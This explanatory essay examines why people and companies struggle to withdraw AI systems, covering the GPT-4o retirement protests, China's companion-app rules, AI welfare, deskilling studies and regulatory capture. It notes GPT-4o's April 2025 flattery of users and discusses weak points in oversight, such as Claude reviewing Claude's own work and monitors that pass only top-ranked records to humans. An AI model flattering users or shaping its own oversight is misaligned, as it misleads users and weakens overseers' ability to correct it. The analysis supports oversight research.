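OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During that time, in April 2025, an update made the model flatter users, and OpenAI reversed it within days. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch presentation, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

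Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. But in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Software developers could still use an older fixed version.

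OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It had also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5. Employees did not need to share the users' feelings to act on them. The company was still offering GPT-4o to subscribers in November 2025, when an employee quoted by Wu called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

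### What the protesters said they had lost

Many of the protesters wrote about something other than the grief that news coverage emphasised. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort, and 13% described practical reliance on it, such as a creative business built around its output. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that expressed both. The study found neither in most of the other posts.

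Some attached users believed that their companion could not exist on any other model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai argues that this belief made leaving for a competitor pointless, so the only remedy was to get OpenAI to reverse its decision.

A third strand of protest concerned rights. Of the posts that used strong language about being forced to switch, 52% also demanded choice, consent or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such language, so the 52% figure is rough. Expressions of grief showed no similar pattern. The abrupt removal seems to have given people a grievance beyond the loss of the model.

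Wu's larger study covers 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its treatment, and a post could fall into two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
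| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but nearly two thirds of these posts did not give it. The reasons are also hard to tell apart, since a person who misses the model's style may be fond of it, find it useful, or both.

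Neither study can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users, because both collected posts by people who had joined a campaign. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only its sorting of the reasons against a human reader's, on a sample of 200.

The results also vary with the language of the post. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. A developer that predicted reactions from its English-speaking users could therefore be badly wrong about other countries.

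Many of the protesters complained that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship, five times each, on GPT-4o and two later models. A language model scored the replies. There was no detectable difference in empathy between GPT-4o, which averaged 8.73 out of 10, and GPT-5-mini, which averaged 8.83.

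The models did differ on safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a script about a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was slightly better at avoiding unsafe advice.

The protesters may have noticed a real change despite these scores. The empathy scores were so close to the maximum that they could hide differences between models, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. People may also have wanted back a tone that the scoring did not capture. But the crisis results suggest that users can be devoted to a model without noticing a serious weakness in it, since few will ever test how it handles an emergency.

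### How attachment reaches someone who does not feel it

Suppose that, compared with withdrawing a model, keeping it running gains its developer £1 million if the model is safe and loses £9 million if it is harmful. The developer should withdraw it when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that withdrawal would also lead attached subscribers to cancel, at a cost of £2 million whether or not the model is safe. Compared with withdrawal, keeping the model now gains £3 million if it is safe and loses £7 million if it is harmful, so the threshold for withdrawal rises to 3/(3 + 7), or 30%.

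Nobody at the company has become fond of the model or misjudged the risk. Yet in the earlier example of a seller who designs the evidence, raising the threshold from 10% to 30% increased the share of harmful agents that keep their access from 5% to 18%. The plumber could face a small version of this problem if two of her fitters threatened to leave when she cancelled the agent.

The cost of losing subscribers may explain why OpenAI gave way in August, but the amount of protest alone can't. Wu found that posting was heaviest around the retirement in February, when OpenAI did not give way. By then users had had some notice and six months to try other models. The company may also have expected to lose fewer customers. None of the studies tests these explanations against each other.

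The protests therefore seem to have delayed the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT by about six months, which could be a very long time if a model were doing serious harm. But OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not declared GPT-4o too dangerous to serve, so restoring it was an easy concession. The case is weak evidence about what a developer would do if users rallied around a model its own staff believed to be a threat.

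### China's rules on emotional dependence

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules, effective 15 July, banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that two of the country's big chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, ended their companion features that day. Qwen's ended immediately, but ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted them.

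Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June. The number who had companions is unclear, but users had created more than 8 million custom characters by May 2024, when the service was much smaller. One student had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day, and she experienced the shutdown as a breakup. Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on a different service, but it never felt the same.

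This grief resembles what GPT-4o's users described, but the companion features still closed on schedule. One likely reason is that China's government made the decision, and it loses no subscriptions when users leave. The companies behind Doubao and Qwen do lose subscriptions, but they could not restore the features without breaking the rules, so users had little to gain by pressuring them. The government is also less exposed to public protest than many others, so it is hard to tell how much the legal arrangement mattered by itself.

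A company can also cut off attached users when it has a strong enough reason. Keeman and Keeman note that Character.ai banned everyone under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. In the arithmetic above, the lawsuits raised the cost of leaving access in place.

A decision that attached users cannot reverse is valuable when it is right, but those users have just as little chance of correcting it when it is wrong. Some of them had found real comfort in their companions. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that she would prefer better regulation to outright bans, with ways for people to save their memories and mourn. The rules also had only a partial effect. Users could take their characters to Maoxiang or rebuild them elsewhere, so much of the attachment may have moved.

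Naito argues that attachment shortens the time in which a company or regulator can intervene, and that intervention may become practically impossible once attachment is widespread. Later events support a weaker claim. Attachment made OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o slower and harder but did not prevent it, and in China attachment apparently caused no delay. Naito's practical advice to measure attachment early, give notice, and let the old and new systems overlap briefly is still sound. However, an overlap suits a routine replacement much better than an emergency, when every extra week leaves people exposed to the harm.

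### When reluctance may be right

All of this treats reluctance as an obstacle, which assumes that switching a system off does not harm it. If an AI system has interests of its own, that assumption may be false, and a person who hesitates may have a real moral reason to do so. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes AI welfare as the study of whether AI systems have interests, preferences and desires, and what people should do if they do. According to Pauketat and colleagues, most experts think AI sentience is possible but does not exist yet, while many members of the public think it already exists or will before 2030.

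If switching a system off would wrong it, that wrong counts against withdrawing access, just as lost subscriptions do, and the threshold for withdrawal should rise. A high threshold therefore doesn't show by itself that a revoker has been captured. Whether she has been depends on whether the harm she is considering is real.

A system's pleas are poor evidence of whether it can suffer. In Horstmann's experiment, a hidden experimenter triggered the Nao robot's cry of fear from another room, so the plea gave participants no evidence about whether Nao could suffer. Silence is no better as evidence, because a developer could train a system that did have interests never to mention them. People might then switch it off as readily as 41 of Horstmann's 42 participants switched off the silent robot. Ignoring every plea could be as serious a mistake as giving in to all of them.

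The strength of the moral objection also depends on what is being withdrawn. Employers cancel employees' company cards even though the employees have full moral status. Even if the plumber's agent has some interest in continuing to exist, taking away its card does not end its existence. The objection is stronger when a developer stops running a model altogether, and strongest when the developer destroys the model's weights, the stored numbers that contain everything the model has learned.

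In November 2025, Anthropic adopted a policy that reflects this distinction. It committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, interviewing models before retiring them, and recording any preferences they express. It did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic had already given Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, but the tool gives the model no right to continue one.

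Keeping a retired model's weights makes retirement reversible. If researchers later concluded that the model had interests, the company could run it again, so a mistaken retirement would do less lasting harm. That should make a conscientious person with the power to revoke access more willing to act when she suspects danger. Weights in secure storage can't spend money or send messages, so the company can preserve a model and still withdraw all its access.

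There are reasonable objections to such a policy. If a system has any interest in running, storage may do nothing to serve it. A model's interview answers depend on its training, which the company controls, so they can't settle whether it has preferences that matter. Treating models as beings with last wishes may also encourage the attachment that makes them hard to retire, and a company that sells access to them benefits from that attachment. Preservation also gives protesters something specific to demand. Wu counted 976 #keep4o posts that asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently of OpenAI.

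These objections apply more to the interviews and the publicity than to the storage, which is a cheap precaution under uncertainty. Storage also helps separate moral concern from other motives. A revoker who worries only that a system might be destroyed should be willing to suspend it during an investigation, provided its weights are safe. If she resists even a short suspension, she may believe the interruption itself would harm the system, in which case she can be asked for her evidence. Otherwise, her reluctance probably has more to do with what she, her customers or her employer would lose.

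## Dependence on the system's work and judgement

A revoker with no emotional attachment to a system may still keep it because she can't manage without it. Some of this dependence is technical lock-in, as when an agent holds the only list of supplier accounts. Dependence can also lie in the revoker herself, where it takes three forms.

The plumber may lose the skill to do the agent's work. Once the agent has ordered every boiler for two years, nobody at her firm can order one quickly, so cancelling the agent would mean weeks of late jobs. She may lose the skill to judge the work, and no longer notice when a price is £200 too high. Or she may rely on the agent's own answers about whether the double payment was serious and whether she should keep the agent on.

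A firm can lose the ability to do the work without losing the ability to judge it, or the reverse. A restaurant critic, for example, can judge a meal she couldn't cook. Losing the ability to do the work makes revoking the agent's access more disruptive for the firm. An owner who can no longer judge the work can't gather her own evidence about it, and asking the agent about its errors only gives her more evidence from the same source.

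### The price of withdrawing access

Suppose that withdrawing access costs the revoker C, whether or not the system is safe, and that leaving it in place costs her H if it is unsafe. If the probability of harm is p, keeping the system costs her pH on average. She should withdraw access when pH is greater than C, so her revocation threshold is

r = C/H.

In the earlier example of a developer with attached subscribers, the cost of losing them raised C.

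Now let H be 100. An owner who hired the agent last week might lose 1 by cancelling it. Once her clerk has left, she might lose 20, and once nobody remembers how the ordering worked, 50. The formula derived earlier, (1 − h)/(1 − r), gives the chance that access survives when a seller designs the evidence to protect it. With h, the initial probability of harm, at 70%, the results are:

| Cost of withdrawal C | Threshold r | Access survives | Harmful agents that keep access |
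|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 20% | 37.5% | 11% |
| 50 | 50% | 60% | 43% |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row, so it is the owner's dependence that makes the seller's selective evidence more effective. If C reached 70, she would keep the agent without any evidence.

A high threshold can be reasonable. If the agent really is worth 50 more than the best alternative, and has a 40% chance of causing a harm of 100, she should keep it, because keeping it loses 40 on average and cancelling it loses 50.

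Perhaps she would lose only 20 by giving up the agent, instead of 50, if she had kept somebody in practice at ordering parts. Because she now stands to lose 50, she is still right to keep the agent, but she accepts an expected loss of 40 when she could have lost only 20. Her mistake was to let the alternative go, and she can't undo it when she has to decide.

Or perhaps she would still lose only 20, but believes she would lose 50 because she hasn't tried working without the agent for two years. Her mistake is then one she is making now, by accepting an expected harm of 40 to avoid a loss of 20. Both owners end up 20 worse off than they need to be. The first should have kept a person in practice before any trouble started, while the second could discover her error by switching the agent off for a week.

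### Losing the skill to do the work

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it only on randomly chosen days.

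In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. These figures come from 1,443 patients, so the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers compared one season with the next, so this was not a randomised comparison, even though they chose the days at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients in the two periods differed, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

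These objections are not equally strong. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of adenomas per examination dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, which is harder to explain if they had lost skill.

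*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and were at 36.3% after losing it, but that remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

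Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop. The software had also not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team describes, found that unaided detection held steady and that the doctors who were best at detection kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though over three years doctors may improve for other reasons.

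If lost skill does return, the plumber's first few weeks without her agent would be the worst, so a trial week without it would exaggerate the long-run loss. She is also most likely to give the agent the card back during those first few weeks.

Short randomized experiments have found losses more often. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had AI help and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than people who never had it. The effect appeared after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so the participants had probably lost some willingness to struggle rather than the skill. That may be just as serious for a revoker, since someone who gives up sooner will restore access sooner.

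How people use an AI's help seems to matter more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was removed, but their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked. Weaker solvers may ask for more help, so part of this could reflect their initial ability. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted AI later did worse without it than students who had practised alone, while a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from its own experiment, and adds that earlier assistants that withheld answers had prevented losses in skill but had not yet produced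 gains compared with having no AI.

Few revokers will use an agent that way. The plumber got hers to avoid thinking about boiler orders, and a version that made her work out each order first would be of little use to her. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. The plumber forgot how to order parts gradually, without ever deciding to.

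There is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly measured skill after exposure to AI.

### Losing the skill to judge the work

Someone who can't do a job can still oversee it if she can tell good work from bad. Shen and Tamkin tested a similar ability in 52 novice programmers. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those who had AI help were weaker at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they had used the help passively, and they saved no significant time. Reading code and finding errors are much of the work of supervising an AI programmer. But the participants were learning something new, so the trial shows a failure to gain these skills, and an experienced engineer might keep hers.

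*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments on checking and similar tasks, and their results conflict. In one experiment lasting several weeks, AI help made people more accurate while they had it, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined from week to week. Karny and colleagues found neither a later loss nor a lasting gain. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who saw contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative, did better on their own immediately afterwards than people who saw only the case for the AI's choice. The form of an explanation may therefore determine whether people learn from it.

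People who rely too much on a machine may also fail to use a skill they still have. This automation bias has long been a concern in medicine and aviation. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports that doctors working with AI are often less accurate than the software alone, because they accept some of its wrong recommendations and dismiss some of its valid alerts. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which suggests that they searched less for themselves. Yet some doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' own study found the alert sound disturbing, and the researchers suspect that the experienced doctors were reluctant to use the tool at all.

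Asking an AI system for its reasons, an obvious defence against deferring to it too readily, can make people defer to it more. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people in Moscow. Before answering, some heard recordings that they believed were an AI, with answers that contradicted those most people give. They moved toward the recorded answers much more when these included a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when they heard only an answer. With the reasoning, they moved about as much as other participants did when a group of people all gave the unusual answer. These were volunteers with nothing at stake, and a professional might resist better. But an overseer who feels safer because the agent explains itself could be deferring to the explanation.

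A plumber who checks the invoices herself is doing the job of the bookkeeper in the earlier example, whose audit protected the plumber less the more often it was wrong. As she gets worse at spotting wrong prices, her own check protects her less too. She may not notice this because nobody tests her, whereas a hospital that measures detection rates can see them fall.

### Using the system to decide about the system

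Suppose the plumber asks the agent to review the invoices it has paid. If it paid one twice because it took two reference numbers to mean two orders, it will probably make the same mistake again and report no problems, even if it isn't trying to protect itself. The review therefore doesn't give her a second, independent check.

The largest study of people handing their judgement to an AI system, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could disempower users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

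The team also rated reliance on a four-level scale, separately from emotional attachment. At the lowest level, the AI is one tool among many. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level, the user can't function without it. The team analysed 3,850 conversations at the top two levels, or roughly one in 400 conversations overall if those were all that reached these levels. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations, the user had no other source of support or had rejected the ones available, and so may have had nobody else to ask whether the AI's advice was good.

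Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment higher than average. Users who had visibly acted against their own values or judgement gave below-average ratings, often because they regretted what they had done, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A developer that relied on user ratings would therefore miss users who had been misled without knowing it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

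We can learn little about dependence at work from these low rates. The researchers screened out purely technical uses, and their scale treats help with technical tasks as harmless. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had rates of risk below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. An owner who had handed over all her purchasing to an AI system could score zero. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their values. The ability to tell whether an AI agent is doing harm is surely one of those skills for anyone responsible for the agent.

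Anthropic also relied on Claude to rate how far people rely on Claude. The researchers checked Claude's ratings against human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human score on a four-level scale. That is a lenient test, because a rater that always answered "mild" would pass it on any sample with few severe cases. The overall pattern is probably still sound.

Other evidence suggests that most users still make the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Research that Anthropic summarises elsewhere found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. This division of labour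 is healthy as long as the person could still recognise a poor choice of method.

### How much of the laboratories' own work AI does

Developers can switch a model off more directly than anyone else, and they now depend on their models for much of their own work. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). In June, Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026) reported that nearly everyone at OpenAI was using the company's agents. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

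IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, gives a measure that covers more than code. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

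In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Taken literally, this means that withdrawing all AI would cut their output by three quarters. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and if it was only twofold, the loss would be half. A company worried about one model could also fall back on the previous one, in which case C is just the difference between the two, but this only helps if the previous model doesn't have the same fault.

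Staff who depend on an AI system can stop using their own skills and lose the ability to judge the system's work. One Anthropic employee wrote that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks can't establish how common this is across the company.

Anthropic also uses Claude to assess Claude. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to the company's code, a Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded, and Claude graded the tasks behind the 26% figure. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, all of which its engineers had missed. That makes the reviewer worth having, but it is less useful against mistakes that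 the writer and the reviewer both tend to make. The test can't show how often that happens, because many of the past bugs were in code that people wrote.

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring picks out about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for a closer look, and human reviewers see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The reviewers see the records that the monitoring ranks highest, so they can't correct a fault that it ranks low. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. It also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company would then have a commercial reason to hand more of the reviewing to Claude, whose own access depends on the result.

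## How regulators come to serve those they regulate

A laboratory that uses a model to review the model's own work relies on the model for information about it, much as a bank inspector relies on a bank for much of what she knows about it. Political scientists and economists have spent decades studying how such overseers come to favour the companies they oversee, which they call regulatory capture. Their theories are about people and firms, so only some of them apply to an AI system.

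### Old age, lobbying and competing interests

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to become more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged.

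The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted this letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described a four-stage life cycle for regulatory agencies. In gestation, public anger about some abuse builds until legislators create an agency. In its youth, the agency is keen but inexperienced, and faces a well-organised industry. By maturity, the public and the legislators have turned to other things, so the agency settles into routine and tries to avoid conflict. In old age, it mainly protects the industry's existing position. This can happen without bribery, because the industry keeps watching the agency after everyone else has stopped.

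The letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that it records a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, and doesn't show that the commission went on to favour the railways.

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, explained capture without relying on an agency's age. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would campaign to save $25, but an industry with billions at stake could afford to lobby full time. ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

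An industry may prefer regulation to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, while a regulator can keep them out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a new major airline start since 1938. He thought it pointless to criticise the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways, because he saw serving the industry as such an agency's normal business.

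His own tests gave the theory modest support. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also examined when states began to license 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to get licences earlier. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". Another ProMarket essay, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and cites the line about regulation "as a rule" as the main example.

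Sam Peltzman amended the theory in 1976. In his model, an official who sets a price loses support from consumers as the price rises but gains support from the industry as its profits rise. The official therefore usually chooses a price between the competitive one and the one a monopolist would charge. Peltzman later also stressed that rules can benefit the public and large firms at once. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. So a company may gain from a regulator's decision without having influenced it.

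### Paying a supervisor to report

These theories explain why an industry wants influence better than they explain what happens between a regulator and the people it reports to. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an early version of work he published in 1986, described a model with three levels. The principal, at the top, lacks the time or knowledge to check the work of a person or firm, so she hires a supervisor to do it. Economists call the person or firm being supervised the agent, but we use "the overseen party" here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

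*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to regulation, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor and a monopoly as the overseen party. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds and claim it found nothing. Congress cannot tell whether such a claim is honest.

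Suppose the overseen party gains an amount D if the supervisor stays silent, and that giving the supervisor a favour worth £1 to him costs 1 + λ pounds. The extra λ covers the waste in the transfer, such as the risk of getting caught, or the fact that most people would rather have £50 than a £50 lunch. The most that the overseen party can offer is then worth D/(1 + λ) to the supervisor. To get an honest report, the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much:

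extra pay for reporting evidence ≥ D/(1 + λ).

The plumber pays an IT consultant to monitor the AI agent that a company sold her. If he reports a fault, she will cancel and the seller will lose £100 of profit, so the seller would spend up to £100 on favours to keep him quiet. If a fifth of what the seller spends is lost in the transfer, £100 of favours is worth £80 to him (in the formula, 1 + λ is 1.25, and 100/1.25 is 80). The plumber therefore has to pay him at least £80 extra for evidence of a fault. If he finds one on every tenth visit, this costs her an average of £8 a visit.

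If half of each favour were lost, £50 would be enough, and if nothing were lost, she would have to pay the full £100. Favours that are easy to give and hard to detect are therefore the most expensive to guard against.

She could also reduce what the seller gains from silence, for example by giving the agent a smaller job. Laffont and Tirole show that Congress would similarly weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs, so that the firm has less to gain from hidden evidence. In both cases the principal loses something even though nobody takes a bribe, so the absence of bribes is poor evidence that the threat of capture had no effect.

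In this model, only groups that benefit when the agency hides evidence have influence over it. Suppose a factory's output pollutes its neighbourhood. The firm wants the agency to hide evidence that its costs are low, because it can then claim they are high and keep the difference. The neighbours want the agency to hide evidence that costs are high, because Congress settles for less output when it is unsure. Neither group wants Congress to be well informed, and their pressures add up instead of cancelling out. Customers who want more output have no reason to pay the agency to hide evidence, so they have no influence in this model.

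The result depends on evidence that a supervisor can't fake, such as a bank statement showing two identical payments, rather than a consultant's impression that the agent's summaries are slanted. If the supervisor could invent faults, an £80 reward would pay him to do so. The model also assumes that he looks for faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier bargain, in which the supervisor accepts a favour to stop monitoring. He then has no evidence to hide, and can earn the reward only if he starts monitoring again.

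In practice, favours are seldom cash, because cash can be traced. Tirole gives examples from factories, where workers who get on with their foreman spare him strikes and complaints, and from defence, where contractors take the blame for officials' failures and later give them jobs. These bargains can go unspoken. They are easier to keep in a long relationship, because each side can return the other's favours later, and Tirole suggests this is one reason why firms move managers around and hire outside consultants.

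### Sincere regulators

Tirole's supervisor knows that he is hiding something, whereas the regulators described by the law professor James Kwak in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) honestly come to see things as the industry does. Kwak wanted to explain why American bank regulators gave banks much of what they wanted for most of two decades, up to the crisis of 2007 to 2009. He proposes three routes, which he calls identity, status and relationships.

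People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when they were assigned to it at random. In one experiment that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the company's own regulator, thinking he was from the new agency. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

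People also defer to those with high status, even on matters where the status is irrelevant. In one society, people listen to great turtle hunters more than to others on public affairs. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel-winning economists supported their case for free markets. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics might reasonably have treated that support as evidence, but it also made the industry's view prestigious.

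Regular contact matters because people care what their acquaintances think of them. A study found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch them, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Industry has an advantage because it can afford to meet with regulators regularly. The head of the US derivatives regulator said in 2011 that more than 90% of 475 recent meetings at the agency had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

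Overload makes these problems worse. American agencies must consider every submission, and Kwak summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that interest groups can exploit this duty by overwhelming officials with complex material, which she calls information capture. Officials who can't evaluate everything fall back on shortcuts, such as whether they already trust the sender.

Most of the experiments behind these ideas involved students, soldiers or small amounts of shoppers' money, and none measured a regulator's decision. The bank regulators may simply have been persuaded by arguments that many good economists accepted at the time. Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), two years after his chapter appeared, that he could not isolate the effect, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to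 school together. Social ties plausibly influence regulators, but he can't say how much.

### Inspectors and their next jobs

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tested the idea of capture in 1992 by interviewing inspectors of Australian nursing homes. They measured whether inspectors identified with the industry, whether they sympathised with homes that struggled to meet standards, and whether they lacked toughness. These were separate traits. An inspector could sympathise with a struggling manager and still enforce the rules strictly. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depended a good deal on the situation, and doubted that limits on moving between government and industry would do much to prevent it.

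The movement of officials between government and industry, known as the revolving door, is the form of capture people complain about most. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. That count doesn't measure how the prospect of an industry job affects officials still in government. An official who hopes for such a job might go easy on a potential employer, or she might be especially tough to show employers her skill.

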